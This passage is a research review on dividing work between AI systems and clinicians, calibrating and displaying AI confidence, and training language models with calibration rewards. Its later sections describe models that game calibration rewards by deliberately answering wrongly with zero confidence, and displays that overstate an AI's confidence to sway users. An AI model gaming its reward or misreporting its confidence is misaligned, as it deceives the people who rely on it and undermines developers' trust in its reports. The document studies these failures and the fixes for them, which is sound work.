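Screening data contain few cancers, so many different cut-offs may fit the past cases equally well but perform differently on new ones. To address this, CoDoC smooths its estimates, so that the estimate for each score also draws on cases with similar scores. It uses separate cases to choose the amount of smoothing. This worked about as well as a direct search for the best cut-offs when there was plenty of data, and better when there was little. Dvijotham and Cemgil describe a typical pattern in which CoDoC accepts the AI's very low and very high scores and sends the middle range to a clinician.

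### CoDoC's results on past cases

The largest test used British breast screening, where two readers interpret each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. CoDoC learned from 60,755 cases, including 1,198 cancers. The test set covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. A second test used 7,074 American breast exams and a different AI. A third used chest X-rays from 23,954 people at tuberculosis centers in Dhaka, half for training and half for testing, with five commercial AI systems. There the task was to decide who needed a laboratory test. The table gives sensitivity and specificity in percent:

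| Test | CoDoC | Clinicians | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, deferring to one reader | 64.4 / 96.5 | 62.7 / 92.8 | 64.9 / 93.9 |
| UK, deferring to double reading | 68.3 / 96.9 | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 |
| US breast exams | 96.7 / 90.9 | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 |
| Tuberculosis, AI system 3 | 89.2 / 67.7 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 89.7 / 62.7 |
| Tuberculosis, AI system 5 | 91.8 / 71.7 | 89.4 / 62.4 | 92.8 / 69.1 |

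In the British test with double reading, CoDoC achieved complementarity and reduced the number of human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% fall in false positives, although the specificities in the table imply about 20%. With different settings, CoDoC could instead raise sensitivity to 71.0%, at a specificity of 95.1%. The American result is based on only about 30 cancers. CoDoC and the clinicians each missed one of these, and the AI missed four.

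For tuberculosis, CoDoC improved on three of the five AI systems but not on the two strongest. To find out why, the researchers let CoDoC use up to ten separate ranges for deferral and trained it on the test cases themselves, which gives an upper limit for any rule based on the score. Even then, it hardly improved on the two strongest systems. Their scores contained almost no information about which X-rays a radiologist would read better than the AI, and recalibration could not have added it.

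The British AI was less accurate on an American population, but after learning from local cases, CoDoC still improved on both the AI and the clinicians. CoDoC also improved the sensitivity or specificity of every British reader, including those absent from its training data. It deferred to clinicians more often for women over 70, on whom the AI did worse, although it didn't have their ages.

All of these tests replayed old records, and no clinician worked with CoDoC. The calculations assume that clinicians would have read the deferred scans as they originally did. In practice, they would know that the AI's score had led the system to defer a scan, and they would see fewer and harder cases, either of which could change how they read. Dvijotham and colleagues say that measuring the real gains would require prospective studies.

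### Screening trials that assign readers by AI score

The best prospective evidence comes from MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden's public breast screening program. The AI gave each exam a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each exam scored 1 to 9, and two read each exam scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every exam. The AI never decided alone, as it can under CoDoC.

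*Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. According to the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, later results showed 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI against 5.0 without, with 44% less reading work and no significant rise in false positives. In the newest results, the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, which appear between screenings and suggest that the earlier screening missed something. This was enough to show that the new procedure was no worse, but not that it was better. Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

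The trial shows that a hospital can safely use a score that isn't a probability to assign readers. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the assignment, because the radiologists also saw the AI's findings while reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each exam without seeing the AI's results. A high AI score could send an exam to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it. This approach also did better than conventional reading.

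A fixed cut-off can select different exams after the manufacturer updates the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. The share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45%. A screening program that updates its AI therefore needs to recheck the cut-off it uses to decide which exams go to two readers.

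### Why dividing cases can beat assisting the clinician

If clinicians have information that the AI lacks, showing them the AI's prediction should in theory be better than assigning each case to either the AI or a clinician. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* with 227 professional radiologists and 324 past cases from Stanford's hospitals. The researchers always showed the radiologists the chest X-ray and varied whether to add the AI's probabilities for various conditions, the patient's clinical history, or both. Five experienced chest specialists provided the reference diagnoses, so accuracy here means agreement with expert opinion.

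The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUROC, which measures how well it separated patients with a condition from those without, was 0.85. An ideal combination of human and AI judgments would have reached 0.88. But seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, even though their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

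Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. In the model that best fits the data, a radiologist's log-odds after seeing the AI are

0.26 × (log of the AI's evidence) + 0.88 × (log-odds from the radiologist's own reading).

The AI's evidence is how many times more often it gives such a prediction when the condition is present than when it is absent.

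If 10% of patients have a condition, an AI prediction of 40% raises the odds from 1:9 to 2:3, a factor of six. Suppose the radiologist has noticed a faint shadow and estimated the probability at 20%, and the AI's prediction reflects only that same shadow. The radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 20%, but the model predicts that the radiologist will raise the estimate to 32%. This could happen even if the AI's prediction were perfectly calibrated.

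The researchers then calculated the best way to handle each case, given the AI's prediction and the cost of a radiologist's time. Most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more should go to a radiologist with AI assistance, so training could change the best division of cases. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar theoretical conclusion. When people ignore a large overlap between their information and the AI's, assistance is never the best choice, and as the AI improves, the best system switches directly from humans alone to AI alone.

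The lack of improvement in the radiology experiment is typical. Most of the more than 100 experiments with human-AI teams in a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) did not find complementarity, as Peng and colleagues note. But only three of the experiments split the work by what people and AI each did best, according to Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*. The meta-analysis is therefore strong evidence against expecting a gain from simply putting a person and an AI together, but it is only weak evidence about systems like CoDoC, which divide the work between them.

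### Choosing between automation and assistance

A calibrated score is useful for dividing scans between an AI and clinicians if the hospital also measures how accurate clinicians are at each score. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) develops a method for this and tests it on fact-checking. The AI gives a calibrated probability x that a statement is true. If the system follows the AI, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger, so the researchers need to measure only V(x), the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see x.

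The system should automate a case when the AI's accuracy is higher than V(x). For example, if people are right 88% of the time when they see a probability of 95%, the system should decide those cases itself. If they are right 70% of the time when they see 60%, it should leave those cases to them. This rule accounts for any mistakes people make with the AI's number without having to model them.

In the experiment, the best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the rest, along with the AI's probability. Hiding the probability for those cases made almost no difference, so nearly all the benefit came from dividing the work. A second round tested five policies, and their accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. The first round used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026,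 the best policy would still leave some cases to people but would be barely more accurate than full automation.

### Training the AI for the team

CoDoC and the fact-checking method both leave the AI unchanged. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, instead trained the AI to maximize the team's score. In their model, a person sees the AI's recommendation and confidence, then either accepts the recommendation or solves the case themselves. In the main experiments, a correct decision adds 1 point, a wrong one subtracts 1, and solving a case subtracts half a point. The simulated person never makes mistakes, so solving always yields 0.5 points, and accepting a recommendation does at least as well on average only if its chance of being right is at least 75%.

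The AI's accuracy on cases below 75% confidence then doesn't matter, because the person will solve them anyway. A simple classifier might therefore help the team more by specializing in the cases where the person will rely on it, much as Mozannar and Sontag intended with joint training. On an artificial dataset designed to show the effect, specializing lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 85.8% to 69.3% but raised the team's actual payoff from 0.593 to 0.654 per case.

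On four real datasets covering credit, repeat offending and hospital deaths, the actual payoff fell with both types of classifier the researchers tried. For hospital deaths, the linear classifier's actual payoff fell from 0.800 to 0.765, even though the expected payoff that training maximized rose from 0.694 to 0.760. On one credit dataset, the classifier learned to be uncertain about every case, so the person had to solve them all.

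Bansal and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the two measures of payoff. They say that the expected payoff rewards calibrated confidence, but under their formula the AI does best on accepted cases by claiming certainty. The training reward for an accepted case is 2r − 1, where r is the probability the AI gives to the correct label. If a recommendation is right 80% of the time and the AI reports 80%, the average reward is 0.36. If the AI reports 100%, it is 0.6. The actual payoff is 0.6 either way, because the person accepts both. The absolute difference between confidence and outcome also favors claiming certainty.

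The formula also undervalues honest recommendations. An AI that reports 80% earns 0.36 in training, less than the 0.5 it would earn by appearing uncertain and leaving the case to the person. Leaving the case to the person lowers the actual payoff from 0.6 to 0.5. This may be why training made the credit classifier uncertain about everything.

The researchers also tried a loss that equals the ordinary logarithmic loss on accepted cases and is constant elsewhere, but it improved results only marginally at best. To find out how much improvement was possible, they reduced each dataset to two features and searched exhaustively for the linear classifier with the highest actual payoff. On new cases from the four real datasets, this classifier beat the one trained with the logarithmic loss by at most 0.007 points per case, and on two of the datasets it did worse because it had overfitted.

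## Showing an AI's confidence to a human decision maker

Sometimes a person decides every case and the AI's confidence is only advice, as when a doctor reads a program's probability of disease before choosing a treatment. People often give such advice the wrong weight, as the radiologists who saw an AI's predictions did. A miscalibrated estimate might therefore lead them to better answers if its error offsets theirs, even though they would seem to need calibrated estimates to judge how much weight the advice deserves.

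### A display fitted to human behavior

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this on four tasks of 32 two-choice questions each. Participants judged which of two periods a painting came from (Art), which of two American cities a photograph showed (Cities), whether a text from Reddit was sarcastic (Sarcasm), and how much a person described in census data earned (Census). They answered by moving a pointer along a scale from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other. A marker then showed the "AI's" advice on the same scale, and they could move the pointer again. Confidence in correct answers raised their pay and confidence in wrong ones lowered it, but they got no feedback on individual questions. The researchers built the AI by averaging an earlier group's responses, and it was roughly calibrated, with an ECE of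 0.074.

The researchers first recorded how 49 to 79 people per task used this advice. People changed their response only about half the time, so the researchers modeled the use of advice in two steps. One small neural network estimates the chance that a person will move the pointer, and another estimates how far they will move it if they do. Both networks use the person's first response, the advice, and details such as age and education. On new participants, the first network predicted whether they would move the pointer with an AUROC above 0.81, and the second explained 73% of the variation in how far they moved it.

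They then used this model to design a better display. If the advice favors an answer with probability p, its log-odds are L = log(p/(1 − p)). The new display shows the confidence whose log-odds are

αL + β,

where neither α nor β can be negative. α controls how fast the displayed confidence rises with the real one, and β sets a minimum. With α = 1 and β = 0, nothing changes. With α = 1 and β = 1, a confidence of 0.75 appears as 0.89, and one of 0.51 appears as 0.74. The recommended answer stays the same. The researchers chose the values that gave simulated people the best final responses, measured by the logarithmic score. The best β was large, which suggests that people ignore advice unless it looks fairly confident.

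In the final experiment, 50 new American participants per task saw either the original or the modified advice, chosen at random. The modified advice improved final accuracy and confidence in the correct answer on nearly all tasks. The gains were larger on Art and Cities, where the advice was right 90% and 87% of the time, than on the other two tasks, where it was right 78% of the time. The researchers repeated Art and Cities with 50 British participants per task. The modified advice raised their final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on Art and 1.7 on Cities, and their confidence in the correct answer by about 7 points on both. With both countries combined, the improvements in accuracy and confidence were statistically significant.

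A further test on Art, with 100 participants, helps explain the gains. Two of the displays gave every answer the same confidence:

| Display | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| Fitted overstatement | 69.9% | 82.7% |
| Same high confidence for every answer | 70.3% | 81.5% |
| Same moderate confidence for every answer | 63.2% | 79.8% |

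A display with no information about which answers were doubtful did almost as well as the fitted one, though each group had only 23 to 28 people. Most of the benefit probably came from persuading people to follow advice that was better than their own judgment. Anyone who always copied the advice would have scored about 90%. The researchers had told participants that the advice was about 80% accurate, so on Art the display's overstated confidence partly made up for their understatement of the advice's accuracy.

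### When overstatement helps and when it hurts

Suppose a doctor puts the chance of an infection at 0.4 and a calibrated AI puts it at 0.75. If half of all such patients are infected and the two estimates rest on independent evidence, the correct combined odds are the product of the two odds, 2/3 × 3 = 2, which is a probability of 0.67. A doctor who moves halfway towards the advice ends at 0.575. If the display says 0.95 instead, she ends at 0.675, which is almost exactly right. The same overstatement has different effects on other doctors and other patients:

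| First estimate | Distance moved towards the advice | Correct belief | Final belief if told 0.75 | Final belief if told 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Half | 0.67 | 0.575 | 0.675 |
| 0.4 | A quarter | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 0.4 | Nine tenths | 0.67 | 0.715 | 0.895 |
| 0.2 | Half | 0.43 | 0.475 | 0.575 |

If the doctor treats every patient whose risk of infection she estimates to be above 0.5, overstatement corrects her decision in the second row. In the third row, she already trusts the AI too much, and overstatement leaves her far too confident. In the last row, she has stronger evidence against infection, and overstatement turns a correct decision not to treat into a wrong one.

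Overstatement also makes the decision maker's final belief less accurate whenever the advice favors the wrong answer. In the first row, a third of the patients are not infected. For them, the Brier score of the doctor's final belief is 0.46 with the overstated display and 0.33 with the calibrated one. The overstated display still has the better average score, 0.222 against 0.231, because there are twice as many infected patients.

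Vodrahalli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by calculating the ideal display for a person whose behavior they know exactly. If she follows advice only when the AI's confidence exceeds her own by 0.1, the display should exaggerate that confidence just enough to persuade her, and only when following the advice is better. If she overrates the advice, the display should understate the AI's confidence. A formula based only on the AI's confidence can't do this, because the right correction depends on what the person already believes.

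### Why calibrated confidence can fail a rational person

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that even a rational person may be unable to make the best decisions when shown an AI's calibrated confidence. The paper defines a person as rational if an increase in her own confidence or the AI's, with everything else the same, never makes her less willing to act.

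Suppose a clinic has 200 patients. The doctor forms an opinion of each one before she sees the AI's probability of illness, which is either 30% or 70%:

| | AI says 30% | AI says 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor doubts illness | 60 patients, 18 ill (30%) | 20 patients, 2 ill (10%) |
| Doctor suspects illness | 40 patients, 12 ill (30%) | 80 patients, 68 ill (85%) |

The AI is calibrated, since 30 of the 100 patients it gives a 30% chance of illness are ill, as are 70 of the 100 it gives a 70% chance. The doctor's opinion is informative too. She doubts that the 20 patients at the top right are ill because she recognizes old scars that the AI mistakes for signs of illness.

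If missing an illness is four times as bad as a needless test, testing is worthwhile when the risk exceeds 20%. The best policy is therefore to test everyone except the 20 patients with scars. But among the patients she doubts are ill, the doctor would then have to test those with an AI probability of 30% and not those with 70%. A doctor who is rational in this sense would never do that, so the best she can do is test everyone. This does as much harm as 100 needless tests, compared with 90 under the best policy.

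The remedy is alignment. The AI's confidence is aligned with the person's if the outcome never becomes less likely when one or both confidences rise and neither falls. The clinic violates this because the risk drops from 30% to 10% along the top row. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that with perfect alignment, some rational policy is also the best policy. If the violations are no larger than α, the best rational policy loses at most

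α × (cost of a missed case + 1.5 × cost of a needless action)

per decision. In the clinic this is 0.2 × (4 + 1.5) = 1.1, but the actual loss is only 0.05 per patient, so the guarantee can be very loose.

Multicalibration ensures alignment if the subgroups are the levels of the person's confidence. A clinic can achieve this by sorting past cases by the doctor's confidence and applying histogram binning within each group, so that the AI's score becomes the share of patients in its bin who were ill. The doctor would then see 10% for the patients with scars, 85% for the 80 at the bottom right and 30% for everyone else, and testing everyone above 20% would be the best policy. The clinic needs more data for this, because each level of the doctor's confidence requires its own estimates. The doctor also has to state her opinion before the AI gives its number.

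The decision maker also has to know that the number already takes her opinion into account. In the infection example, the multicalibrated AI would show 0.67 to a doctor who started at 0.4. If she still moved only halfway towards it, she would end at 0.53, further from the truth than the 0.575 she reached with the original number. Alignment lets a rational person make the best decisions, but it doesn't ensure that people give the advice the right weight.

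### Testing alignment with a card game

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for violations of alignment in the data from the four tasks of Vodrahalli and colleagues, using 15,063 predictions by 471 people. The Cities task had only one violation. It was also the only task where people who had seen the advice separated the two possible answers better than the advice alone did. But the tasks differ in many other ways, and the paper advises caution about its conclusions.

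In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) varied alignment within a single task. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards. They guessed the color of a card drawn at random from the pile and stated their confidence. They then saw the AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. The researchers calibrated the AI by pairing the piles. For each probability it gave, the share of red cards was higher than that probability in one pile and lower by the same amount in another.

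The experimenters controlled alignment by choosing which cards to show. In the low-alignment group, if a pile had more red cards than the AI's number implied, the game tended to show black ones, and vice versa. Participants therefore tended to be more confident of red when red was less likely, among piles with the same AI probability. A second group saw a fair sample of cards, and a third saw samples biased in the opposite direction, so their confidence rose with the true share of red. Each group had about 100 people.

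When their first guess was not the best one, participants in the two groups with better alignment switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the low-alignment group. Differences in calibration can't explain this, because the low-alignment group had the lowest measured ECE, at 0.036, compared with 0.055 and 0.090 in the other two.

A fourth group played the low-alignment game with an AI that the researchers had multicalibrated using data from 302 other participants. Multicalibration reduced the largest violation of alignment from 0.20 to 0.12, but participants made the best final guess only about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for even this gain was strong only when their first guess had already been the best one. A developer can usually change only the AI's confidence estimate, so the 2-point gain is a better guide to what a developer can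 achieve than the 15-point difference, which came from changing the cards people saw and therefore the quality of their own evidence.

Alignment may help more with practice. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) analyzes a person who learns the outcome after every decision. Without alignment, she may have to learn the right choice separately for every combination of her confidence and the AI's. If she distinguishes four levels of confidence and the AI gives 12 values, there are 48 combinations. With perfect alignment, she needs to learn only four thresholds for the AI's confidence, one for each level of her own. In data from two earlier experiments, simulated learners who assumed perfect alignment could do better than those who didn't, even though the alignment was imperfect.

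### Miscalibrated confidence in repeated use

Overstatement does not reliably help even in a single session. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities in photographs with the help of an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. The calibrated version raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, the overconfident one by 7.2 and the underconfident one by 6.5. People accepted more wrong advice when the AI was overconfident and rejected more correct advice when it was underconfident. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident. Overstatement may have worked better for Vodrahalli and colleagues because their advice was more accurate, so persuading people to follow it helped more.

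In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and gave them feedback during practice. This time, 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognized that it was overconfident. That group accepted wrong advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often, so their results did not improve. Developers who overstate an AI's confidence may therefore lose the benefit if they disclose it.

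Users may also discover the overstatement themselves. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants repeatedly predicted whether an AI's answer was correct from its stated confidence alone. They improved with practice when the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and even when higher confidence meant lower accuracy. In the infection example, a doctor who learns that a stated 0.95 means 0.75 ends at 0.575 again, so the overstatement does little harm but no longer helps.

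Some users respond to overstated confidence by trusting the AI less in general. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people bet up to 10 cents on whether an AI's answers were right, over 60 questions with feedback. After ten calibrated answers, one group saw five wrong answers given with at least 70% confidence. On the remaining answers, which were all calibrated, this group earned 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 cents for people who had seen no such errors. People who instead saw five correct answers given with low confidence earned 4.2 cents. Five glaring errors in a row are a harsher test than a moderate overstatement, but a display that overstates confidence will produce confident errors more often.

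Dhuliawala and colleagues see no contradiction between their results and those of Vodrahalli and colleagues, who did not study how trust changes over time. But the two results mean that when a display overstates the AI's confidence, a developer can't judge it from its effect on first-time users.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people adjusted their reliance on a conversational AI only when they learned the correct answers. Without that feedback, a model that had always been wrong remained as persuasive as one that had always been right. Overstated confidence is therefore likely to keep its influence mainly where users can't check the answers and so can't detect the errors it causes.

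### How people read a language model's confidence

Language models usually express confidence in words, and people often have to infer it from the style of an answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared the internal probabilities of GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o with the judgments of people who read the models' explanations. The internal probabilities separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers' judgments did so with an AUROC of only about 0.59 to 0.60. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident without helping them tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

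The researchers then had the models write versions that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". When they kept only the judgments in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, readers' confidence was better calibrated and better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. But accuracy did not improve on the multiple-choice questions, where participants also gave their own answers. Most participants knew too little about the subjects to find a better answer when the model was unsure. Well-communicated confidence can improve a decision only if the person can act on it, such as by looking the answer up or asking an expert.

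The same words can also mean different things to different readers. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual speakers the openings of an AI's replies to hard geography questions, such as "I think it's...", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People were more likely to rely on an uncertain reply in Japanese than on its English translation. The models they tested express more uncertainty in Japanese, but readers discount it more in that language, which cancels out the benefit. A correction fitted to one group of users may therefore be wrong for another. The overstatement that Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted to Americans carried over to Britons, but both groups read the same language, so that is an easy test.

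### Honest alternatives to overstatement

An AI that shows 0.95 when its own probability is 0.75 misreports its confidence, even if this improves the user's decision. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their display can mislead people and say their methods are not yet suitable for practical use. Such a display can also cause harm beyond the decision the developer tuned it for. A doctor who sees 0.95 may repeat it to the patient or use it to choose a riskier treatment that is justified only above 0.9.

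Multicalibration avoids this objection. Changing the AI's displayed number from 70% to 10% for patients with scars makes it more accurate for them, because only 10% of them are ill. The doctor can use the new number for any other decision about the same patients.

Displaying an AI's confidence can also change how people judge their own ability. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 270 people predicted incomes. Participants' confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's confidence and stayed there after the AI was gone. Feedback weakened the effect. If people imitate the AI's confidence, their own becomes less useful for deciding when to overrule the AI.

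This imitation can sometimes help when the AI understates its confidence. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells were blasts, immature cells that can indicate cancer. They practiced with an AI that was 94% accurate, then took a test without it. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. A second group saw calibrated probabilities, and a third saw only the AI's yes-or-no answers. Only the first group became better calibrated, with an ECE 0.046 lower than before they saw the AI. Accuracy rose by about 3 to 4 percentage points in all three groups. The first group had become less certain in general, and showed no sign of having learned which cells were hard to classify.

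This is the opposite of the distortion that helped in Vodrahalli and colleagues' four tasks, where the aim was to get people to follow good advice immediately. A developer with both aims would need two different numbers. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* says its result does not justify secretly misreporting an AI's confidence. It recommends keeping the calibrated probability available to users and openly labeling any altered number as a teaching aid.

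## Language models rewarded for the confidence they state

A display can adjust an AI's confidence after the fact, but a developer can also train a language model to state its confidence more accurately. The usual method is reinforcement learning. The model writes reasoning and an answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes highly rewarded responses more likely. If the model also writes a confidence between 0 and 1, the reward can depend on that number too. The danger is that the model can improve its calibration by giving answers that are sure to be wrong, because it chooses both the answer and the confidence.

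### Rewarding correctness alone

Under the usual reward, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the stated confidence doesn't affect the reward. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied how this reward affects Qwen2.5-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. The researchers removed one of the two needed paragraphs for a third of the questions and both for another third, so the model often had to answer without enough information.

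Training for correctness raised the model's accuracy on HotpotQA from 39.7% to 63.0%. But when the researchers then asked for its confidence, it nearly always gave a number above 0.9. These numbers distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.50), and their expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.37. On six tests from other domains, the training hardly changed accuracy but raised ECE from 0.40 to 0.46.

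### Rewarding calibration alone

Suppose a developer rewards a language model only for a low Brier score. If an answer has probability q of being correct and the model states a confidence of p, the expected score is again (p − q)² + q(1 − q), and a truthful report removes the first term. A weather forecaster can't change the second term because she doesn't control the weather, but a language model can because it chooses the answer. If its best answer has q = 0.3, a truthful report has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If it leaves the answer blank and states a confidence of 0, the score is 0. Even an answer with q = 0.9 has an expected score of 0.09, so unless the model is certain of an answer, it gets a better score by deliberately answering wrongly and stating a confidence of 0.

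Damani and colleagues took the model they had trained for correctness and continued training it with the Brier score as the only reward. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) both fell to zero. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same collapse in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, on four sets of questions. Accuracy never exceeded 0.03%, whether the only reward was the Brier score or the logarithmic score. When trained for correctness, the same model answered 95% of the easiest mathematics questions correctly.

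Applying the calibration reward only to the text after the answer can prevent the collapse, because the reward then can't influence which answer the model gives. Damani and colleagues tried this, again starting from the model trained for correctness. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53. The model's stated confidence was close to its average accuracy and barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, much like Model 1's constant 0.7 in the earlier example.

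### Rewarding both

Damani and colleagues propose a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which adds the two rewards together. The model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of its stated confidence. The expected reward is

q − (p − q)² − q(1 − q) = q² − (p − q)².

For any answer, the model does best to state p = q, which earns q². Since q² rises with q, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be correct. This proves the paper's main theorem, that the reward favors both the best answer and a truthful report. If one candidate answer has a 60% chance of being correct and another has 30%, truthful reports earn 0.36 and 0.09, and a deliberate error earns at most 0. Misstating the confidence lowers these amounts.

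RLCR changes how much an improvement adds to the expected reward. Raising q from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. Under the correctness reward, each adds 0.1. RLCR therefore gives the model less reason to improve on questions it can hardly answer, though it never rewards doing worse.

### How much weight correctness needs

The theorem depends on the weight given to correctness. The table shows the expected reward for a truthful report under four rewards:

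| Chance that the answer is correct | Brier alone | Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | Correctness + 2 × Brier | Correctness + logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberate error) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

If the Brier score is given double weight, a deliberately wrong answer earns more reward than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success is below 0.5. With the logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, the threshold is about 0.65, so a model that maximizes its reward would give up on every question it has even odds of answering correctly.

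Damani and colleagues give a general condition. Suppose a correct answer earns λ points, and the model then pays a penalty set by a proper scoring rule. The reward favors better answers if and only if, at every confidence p,

(penalty if correct) − (penalty if wrong) ≤ λ.

A correct answer must never earn less than a wrong one with the same stated confidence. Under a proper scoring rule, this is enough to ensure that a model doesn't lose average reward by switching to a likelier answer and stating its confidence accurately. Suppose the model switches from an answer with a 30% chance of being correct to one with a 60% chance but still states 0.3. It is correct more often, so its average reward can't fall. Correcting its stated confidence to 0.6 can't lower the average reward either, because the scoring rule is proper.

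For the Brier score, the left side is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is at most 1. RLCR uses λ = 1, the smallest weight that works. For the logarithmic score, the left side is log((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no weight is large enough. Limiting the range of confidence solves this. Tan and colleagues tested a version that weights the logarithmic score at about 0.19 relative to correctness, which satisfies the condition for every confidence above 1/203. They found no sign of deliberate errors, and suggest treating any lower confidence as 1/203.

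Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to a test proposed by Kalai and colleagues, which states a confidence target t and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Suppose the target is drawn at random, and the model counts as answering whenever its stated confidence p exceeds the target. A model that overstates its confidence will answer at some targets where it loses points on average, and one that understates its confidence will miss some targets where it would gain. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging the score over the targets gives a reward under which the model does best by stating its true confidence and never gains by answering wrongly on purpose. If the targets have density 2(1 − t), which makes low targets more likely than high ones, the average is exactly RLCR's reward, which is 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one.

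### When models learned to answer wrongly

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with each kind of reward. The table gives its accuracy in percent on difficult questions from two mathematics collections, and on easy and hard HotpotQA questions from which the researchers had removed some paragraphs:

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
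| Correctness | 32.3 | 41.9 | 62.7 | 21.0 |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 31.2 | 39.8 | 63.2 | 20.3 |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 31.9 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 9.6 |
| Correctness + logarithmic | 27.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 2.0 |
| Brier alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On HotpotQA, the two faulty rewards did proportionally more damage on hard questions, and the logarithmic reward did more damage than the doubled Brier score, as the theory predicts. The model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On DeepMath, both rewards made it give up entirely. On BigMath, the doubled Brier score did almost no harm, even though the model answered only a third of the hard questions correctly. Damani and colleagues also found no deliberate errors when they trained their larger model on HotpotQA with correctness plus the logarithmic score, and that model reached 59.5% accuracy with an ECE of 0.07.

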